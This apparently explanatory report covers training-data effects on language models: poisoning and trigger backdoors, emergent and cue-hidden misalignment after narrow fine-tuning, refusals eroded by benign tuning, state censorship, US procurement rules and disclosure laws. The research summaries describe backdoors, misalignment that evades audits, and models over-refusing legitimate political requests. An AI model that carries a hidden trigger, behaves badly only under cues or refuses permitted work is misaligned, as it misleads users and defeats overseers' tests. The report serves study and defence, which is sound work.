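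NYU Langone also names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets. But outsiders can't rewrite GPT-4's pretraining data, and Llama 2 appears only in an extrapolation in the passage TechSpot quotes from the paper. The researchers estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles. The vaccine test used 2,000 articles and a twentieth as much text, so the estimate assumes that the number of false articles must grow in proportion to the dataset.

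### A fixed number of documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of documents needed to create one stays nearly the same as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

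With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the larger models read far more ordinary text. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up these shares:

| Model size | Training text | Share made up by the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
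| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A simple calculation suggests why the share matters so little here. Suppose a model only matched the frequencies in its training data. If *f* documents follow a phrase with the planted text and *g* follow it with something else, the model would write the planted text with probability

*f* / (*f* + *g*)

If no ordinary document contains the trigger, *g* is zero and the probability is 1, regardless of how much other text there is. For a false claim about vaccines, *g* is large because many accurate documents cover the same topic. Real models need more than one example, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the number of successive training steps that include planted text. Their result may not apply to false beliefs, because accurate text in the training data contradicts them.

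The fault was also very limited, since the models wrote normally without the trigger and learned no false facts. The pretraining experiments did not involve refusals. In a separate test, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive a developer's full post-training.

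In a fine-tuning test of refusals, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Such small shares defeat an auditor who reads a random sample of the data. If a fraction *q* of the documents is bad, the chance that *n* random documents include none of them is

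(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*qn*)

If a share *q* of the documents is bad, an auditor reading documents at random has to read about 3/*q* of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad document. If we treat shares of tokens as shares of documents, that is 300,000 documents at 0.001% and about 1.9 million at 0.00016%. The auditor also has to recognise a bad document when reading it. A pipeline's ordinary filters might well remove pages of gibberish, but a fluent article with a false claim about a vaccine could pass.

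### Bad answers on one subject

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so people can read more of them. But bad examples can change how a model responds on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also began to answer questions unrelated to code by giving illegal or dangerous advice, praising Nazi ideology and writing that AI should enslave humans.

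The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model rated about 20% of the answers misaligned. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4o, about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and close to zero for weaker models. The choice of questions inflates these rates, since the original study found 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

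GPT-4o did not change in this way when it was trained on secure code, or when it was trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues think it depends on the intent that the answers imply.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The latter complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A model could therefore do well on a refusal test and still volunteer dangerous advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also distinguishes compliance with harmful requests from broad misalignment. It cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers, so rates from different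 studies are only roughly comparable.

GPT-4o also became less truthful when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on it. Its results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, worsened by 19.5 percentage points, and its rate of deception on another test rose by 23.1 points.

They then trained each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure code and on insecure code, in two runs. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored than the version trained on secure code on a 10-point alignment scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

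| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3 30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | none significant | none significant |

Only two of the 12 were affected in both runs. But wrong advice seems to have a stronger effect than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical advice made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, while insecure code had no effect on the model.

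In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets produced more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes had slightly more effect than obvious ones, and they are harder to spot by eye. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

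### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of bad behavior to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Novels, forums and news reports contain helpful experts, but also crooks and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on wrong answers makes wrong answers more likely, and it can do so by strengthening the model's imitation of a character who would give them and who also behaves badly on other subjects.

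Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The feature mostly affected illegal recommendations. A separate feature for sarcasm and satire made answers factually wrong, so malicious answers and false statements may have partly different causes.

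Strengthening a feature can also reduce misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), strengthening a feature linked to the assistant role cut the share of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning:

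*d* = 1 − cos(*a*, *m*)

Here *a* is the activity for the prompt, *m* is the average activity for the training prompts, and cos is close to 1 when *a* and *m* point in nearly the same direction. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

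The format of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. This may partly explain why bad medical advice affected Qwen3-32B and insecure code did not. The findings count against a complete change of character, but not against a milder change that shows more strongly when prompts resemble the training data.

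### How much good data reverses it

The first results on repair were encouraging. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on secure code instead, and after about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. At the end of the repair training, however, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

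Such quick repair may partly result from differences in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed to repair the model, and further training on risky advice hardly affected it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

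Good data can also hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight open questions in two ways, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code, which resembles the training data:

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
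|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format even when only 5% of the mix was insecure code. Training afterwards on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversations did not fully remove it.

The cue can also be an everyday topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

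An auditor who doesn't know what was in the training data would have to guess the cue. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found misaligned answers only when at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Outsiders need access to the model's weights to make that check.

Preventing misalignment may be easier than repairing it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during training and looked for the last version without a significant drop in alignment. In five of the seven affected runs, that version had already learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because skill and misalignment kept rising together in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they studied. Stopping early also requires a test that detects the misalignment,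 and a test may miss misalignment that appears only in response to a hidden cue.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own documents or customer conversations, which can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which such training increased the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

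*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines fine-tuning data with no harmful content and no refusals. Training on such data rewards the model only for predicting the new answers and does nothing to protect its old refusals. The paper measures the damage as the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response, which is close to zero before fine-tuning. It argues that the training disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that routes harmful requests to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, after harmless fine-tuning, models that process sound still detected harmful requests but refused fewer of them.

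If a model can still recognise harmful requests, adding a few examples of refusals to the new data might be enough to keep it refusing them. Mixing in refusals is the usual remedy, and Bianchi and colleagues' work on safety tuning suggests that a small share can be effective. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues offers indirect support. Their data included refusals of harmful requests among as many as 100,000 ordinary examples, and the models continued to refuse such requests when the trigger was absent. The experiment does not show how many refusals a company would need. The company would also need to check that the added examples had not made the model refuse harmless requests.

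## How political rules shape refusals and accuracy

Governments also influence what models learn and what they refuse. China requires developers to control the political content of training data and answers, while the US federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. A single rule can lead a developer to remove text from the training data, train refusals and add a classifier. Users may then get a refusal, an evasion or a false answer.

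### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the political provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must ensure their training data are lawful, screen for illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover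 effects of political alignment*.

The regulator enforces these rules at several stages of development. It reported that during a 2025 campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for web crawling. Other companies improved the models that detect and block political content. Regulators also audit models' answers to sensitive questions.

### The same questions for Chinese and American models

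Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. They based the questions on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. These are the results for prompts in Chinese:

| | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | about 22% |
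| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | about 8% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Answers from the Chinese models were generally shorter, even without the refusals. BaiChuan's averaged only 172 characters.

Pan and Xu call a response completely inaccurate if it lacks the key parts of the correct answer. Some of these responses disputed the question, and others left out the main point, such as one on internet censorship that omitted the Great Firewall. Others were made up, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

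The difference in errors is less certain than the difference in refusals. BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's error rates were within the range of the GPT models, and the researchers' scoring agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time. DeepSeek's error rate still stands out. DeepSeek was also the most capable of the four Chinese models, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain its errors.

The refusal count has problems too. Pan and Xu searched short responses for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", so they may have counted some abstentions as refusals and missed longer evasions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that, across four Chinese models, deflections and heavily qualified help made up 23% of political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English, where the models more often refused outright. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore understate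 the restrictions on Chinese speakers.

Most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year, so the rates reflect an early stage of Chinese model development. Newer models could behave quite differently.

### Separating training text from later tuning

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because censorship removed it from the web before the developer collected any text. Or the developer might have filtered the data, trained the model to refuse, or added an external classifier. Pan and Xu tried to narrow down the causes with two comparisons.

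As a first test, the researchers also asked the questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, refusals should fall sharply in English. All the models refused less in English, but the effect of language was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is evidence against Chinese-language text as the only cause, but a developer can filter English text too, and a refusal learned in one language can carry over to another.

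The second comparison used 30 less sensitive questions from the set, on subjects that people can discuss publicly in China. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so weaker technology or different customers can't easily explain the whole result. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, but it came out of academic research, which might explain its behaviour just as well as its release date does. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

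The type of failure also hints at its cause. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, their models answered health questions falsely instead of abstaining. By analogy, models trained without political text should mostly invent answers, as in the Liu Xiaobo example. A polite refusal more likely comes from post-training or a classifier. This can't settle individual cases, since developers can also train a model to give false or evasive answers.

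Pan and Xu reached the models through online services, which may have their own filters, so tests of downloaded models are a useful check. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on DeepSeek R1 that found censorship in several languages and in smaller models trained on R1's output. At least some of the censorship must therefore be in R1's weights, and companies that build on R1 may inherit it.

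*R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved very differently from DeepSeek's R1, clearly refusing only 13 of 10,030 prompts designed to test for censorship. Most of those 13 were about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Training on Chinese web text therefore doesn't inevitably produce R1's refusals, so DeepSeek's own training choices are the likelier cause. The refusal count doesn't measure whether QwQ's answers were complete or true.

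These studies provide good evidence that tuning contributes to refusals, but they can't measure how much of the inaccuracy comes from filtered text. That would require training two models on different text and tuning them in the same way. An easier test would be to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions.

### State media in training data

An experiment with Meta's Llama 2 shows more directly that political text can change a model's answers. It is one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the main figures in a Fortune article, *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*. The researchers chose the 13-billion-parameter Llama because its training data had included little or no Chinese state media, then trained it on 6,400 news items that the Chinese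 state had scripted. Its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. After training on 64,000 items, its answers described China as democratic, while the original model's described it as an autocracy.

This extra training came last and was concentrated on one kind of text, so it probably had a stronger effect than the same articles would have had scattered through pretraining. But such articles are common in real data. In their study of state media, Waight and colleagues identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3% to nearly 10% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

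Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Without access to the training data, they could not show that state media caused the difference. In a wider audit of 37 countries, models similarly tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English.

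The effect could be strongest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. The usual quality filters alone could leave most of this state media text in the training data, since professional news writing tends to be fluent.

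Some developers deliberately filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), from a European developer, describes removing Russian state propaganda. The team argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so Russian web text on those subjects doesn't reflect what people freely think. The developer still has to decide which text counts as propaganda. Filtering could make the model more accurate about the war in Ukraine, but it could also make the model less able to explain what Russian television broadcasts.

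American models also sometimes apply foreign speech restrictions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

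Five requests per leader is too few for precise comparisons between models, but the overall pattern is clear. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Training a model not to help people break the law may therefore lead it to apply one country's law to users everywhere.

### The US order on "woke AI"

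President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) defines them as follows:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
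- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies to government purchases, not to chatbots sold to the public. It lets vendors meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example in a system prompt or specification. A vendor that breaks the contract and does not fix the problem may have to pay to remove its model.

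OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the budget office's guidance of 11 December, requires agencies to ask for at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, instructions for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also request details of training that affects factual accuracy, the system prompt, the content filters and the results of bias tests. They can ask whether a developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would be useful for a model adapted to Chinese law. The guidance advises agencies to avoid requiring the model's weights where practicable. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

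Neither document specifies a test for neutrality, so agencies have had to supply their own. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* defined neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for bias, for instance with pairs of prompts, and use processes that promote accuracy, including curated data. But accuracy and this kind of neutrality can conflict. If a party's platform contained a false claim about vaccines, a truthful answer would disfavour that party's viewpoint.

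### How agencies have applied the order

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, changed its proposed contract terms twice in 2026. Its March draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own discretionary policies. This ban could have covered much of the safety tuning described earlier. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft removed the ban but made the neutrality rule stricter. Contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft required only commercial efforts. The June draft also listed training-data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts as ways a vendor might introduce ideology.

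Contractors objected that they often resell models they don't control. A trade coalition said its members generally could not "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The clause that took effect on 19 October is much milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias or make answers less truthful. The government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

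The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles and told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore face several definitions of neutrality.

### The case for and against the order

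The administration argues that ideological training can make a model inaccurate, and that the government shouldn't pay for such models. Its best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. In the order, the administration blames training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. It also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump used harsher terms at the signing, condemning "woke Marxist lunacy".

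These examples show that tuning can produce false outputs and uneven refusals, but not how often either happens or whether a neutrality rule would fix either problem. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty has a firmer basis, because researchers can already test whether a model abstains when it doesn't know an answer.

Critics worry about who will decide what is neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations told the GSA that its June draft was technically infeasible and open to political misuse. The government could use undefined standards and its own benchmarks to penalise a model for answers that a particular administration disliked. The October clause partly addresses this objection by removing most of the neutrality language, but it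 keeps the government's tests.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. She supports the policy's aim but objects that the budget office lets vendors evaluate themselves and asks agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. She also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is true. That claim is too strong as an objection to standards, because training and search can reduce error rates and outsiders can measure the result. But she is right that a vendor's own scores are weak evidence of compliance.

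### Grok and the claim to seek the truth

Elon Musk's company xAI promotes its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". The claim matters for federal purchasing because xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency.

Grok's best-known political failures involved its instructions. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. That July, a published prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. After Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI removed the instruction and apologised, blaming a separate code update that had brought back older instructions. Outsiders could see some of these changes in the published prompts, but could not learn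 anything from them about Grok's training data or tuning.

Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office that buying Grok would violate Trump's order. Their examples included the South Africa posts and Grok's apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. These cases are serious, but critics selected them, so they don't show how often Grok makes such errors. Hickok adds that Grok 4 launched without a system card, and that its later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about how xAI was reducing it. In March 2026 she wrote that the government was still expanding its use of Grok.

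In the general factual tests described earlier, Grok 4 gave many wrong answers and the later Grok 4.20 had a low hallucination rate, but neither test focuses on contested political claims. The Oversight Board test shows that Grok 4 Fast will write political criticism, but not that the criticism is accurate. The evidence supports xAI's claim to have made Grok less restrictive and, in one later version, more cautious about answering when it lacks the facts, but it doesn't show that Grok is especially truthful about politics.

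### Tests of political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from different political positions. A model grades the answers for problems such as expressing political opinions, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any sign of it. That estimate includes responses on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

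Anthropic's November 2025 test pairs requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Osmonbekov cites Anthropic's score of 94% for Claude. Grok 4 scored 96% on the same test, so a model can score well despite the failures described above.

The way a developer combines the results affects what such a test can detect. If *h* is the helpfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, a simple measure of bias is the average of *h*(left) − *h*(right) over all pairs. In an invented example, three very different models get a perfect score:

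| | Average helpfulness, left | Average helpfulness, right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both sides well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refuses both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the left on half the topics and the right on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Anthropic avoids these two mistakes by judging each pair on its own and reporting refusals separately. It still has to decide which topics to include and what counts as the opposite of a request. Both companies' tests centre on American politics, so they could miss the differences between languages that Waight and colleagues found. The grader may also share the tested model's biases, especially if the same company trained both.

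A test of balance cannot establish accuracy, because two essays can be equally persuasive and contain equally many invented statistics. When one side's request rests on a false premise, a good answer should correct it, but the grader may then see that answer as less helpful. Testing political accuracy requires questions with documented answers, like those Pan and Xu used, but many political disputes are about values and have no such answers.

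## What developers disclose about data and safety tuning

Researchers could explain refusals and false answers much better if they knew what each model learned from. Pan and Xu, for example, could not tell how much of the Chinese models' inaccuracy came from filtered text. Developers used to decide how much to reveal, but the European Union and California now require them to publish a summary of their training data. Both laws deal mainly with where the data came from, so the summaries contain much less about how developers filter text and teach refusals.

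### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The requirement has applied to new models, including open ones, since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

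The summary must cover every stage of training, and the notice explicitly includes alignment and fine-tuning, so the summary must include safety-tuning data. Developers sort their data by origin, not by purpose. Refusals written by a model count as synthetic data, and the developer has to name or describe that model, while refusals written by people belong under "other sources". Developers do not have to give the number of refusals or the rules behind them in either case. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, an earlier proposal for the form, argued that data for pretraining, fine-tuning and safety need different kinds of documentation.

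Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that they used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The about 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts in Olmo 3's safety data would fall far below that, even with several thousand tokens of reasoning and response for each. A developer could therefore use a well-known refusal dataset without naming it.

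Filtering comes up in only a few places. A developer that uses part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to selecting that part. It must also describe in general terms how it removes illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" from this second requirement, so it doesn't cover most quality filters. It might not cover a filter for text about biological weapons either, because much of that text is legal. The Commission says it wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

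The figures are also very rough. Developers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They report the amount left after filtering, so readers can't work out how much the filters removed. They also don't have to disclose the mix of sources. Olmo 3's developers reduced the share of Wikipedia text and included mathematical pages several times, and neither choice would appear in an EU summary.

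A developer that crawls web pages itself must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by amount of text, though small companies may list fewer. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it doesn't have to list the domains it contains. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European think tank Open Future welcomes the coverage of all training stages but criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact sizes and composition.

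### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the 12 items that developers must cover in a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The items include the data's sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material.

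Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. This requirement is broader than the EU's field on illegal content because it also covers quality and safety filters. But the law doesn't define how much detail is enough, so a developer could try to answer in one sentence. None of the 12 items covers safety tuning, although fine-tuning that materially changes a system can bring it under the law.

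| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filters | General approach, if the developer used part of a large public dataset | Whether the developer modified the data, and why |
| Safety filters | General description, for illegal content only | Whether the developer modified the data, and why |
| Examples of refusals | Included by origin, with no separate count | No specific item |
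| Models that wrote training data | Names or descriptions | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Rules on what to refuse | Not required | Not required |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Not required | Not required |

OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements under the law, but neither named a specific dataset. According to Goodwin, Anthropic mentions post-training, but as a way to reduce personal information in Claude's answers. US federal agencies buying a model can ask for more, including details of training that affects accuracy, but the vendor's reply doesn't have to be made public.

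xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) has the details). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

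xAI then appealed. In May, it told the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the judge's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Outside groups had until 22 July to file briefs, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, expected the court's opinion later in 2026. Whatever the appeals court decides about the emergency request, the main case could continue.

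### The audit of EU summaries

Developers were slow to comply with the EU law. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each released new models in the EU with only a short passage about their data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary. More summaries appeared as enforcement approached, and by 7 August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group that finds and grades them, had found 39.

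By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The team also listed 46 models that had no summary it could find but, in its preliminary judgement, needed one. These include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss, the open-weight model whose pretraining data OpenAI filtered for dangerous biology.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, explain the two grades. A summary earns a high grade for transparency if it is clear, complete, consistent and accurate, and a high grade for usefulness if people can find it, understand it and act on it. The researchers score each section of a summary separately, then combine the scores. These are some of the results:

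| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Most of the top grades went to small European developers, and the French company Pleias got an A+ for both. Lack of staff therefore can't explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did poorly. DeepSeek releases its models' weights but got a lower grade for transparency than all three, so a model that anyone can download may still come with very little information about its data.

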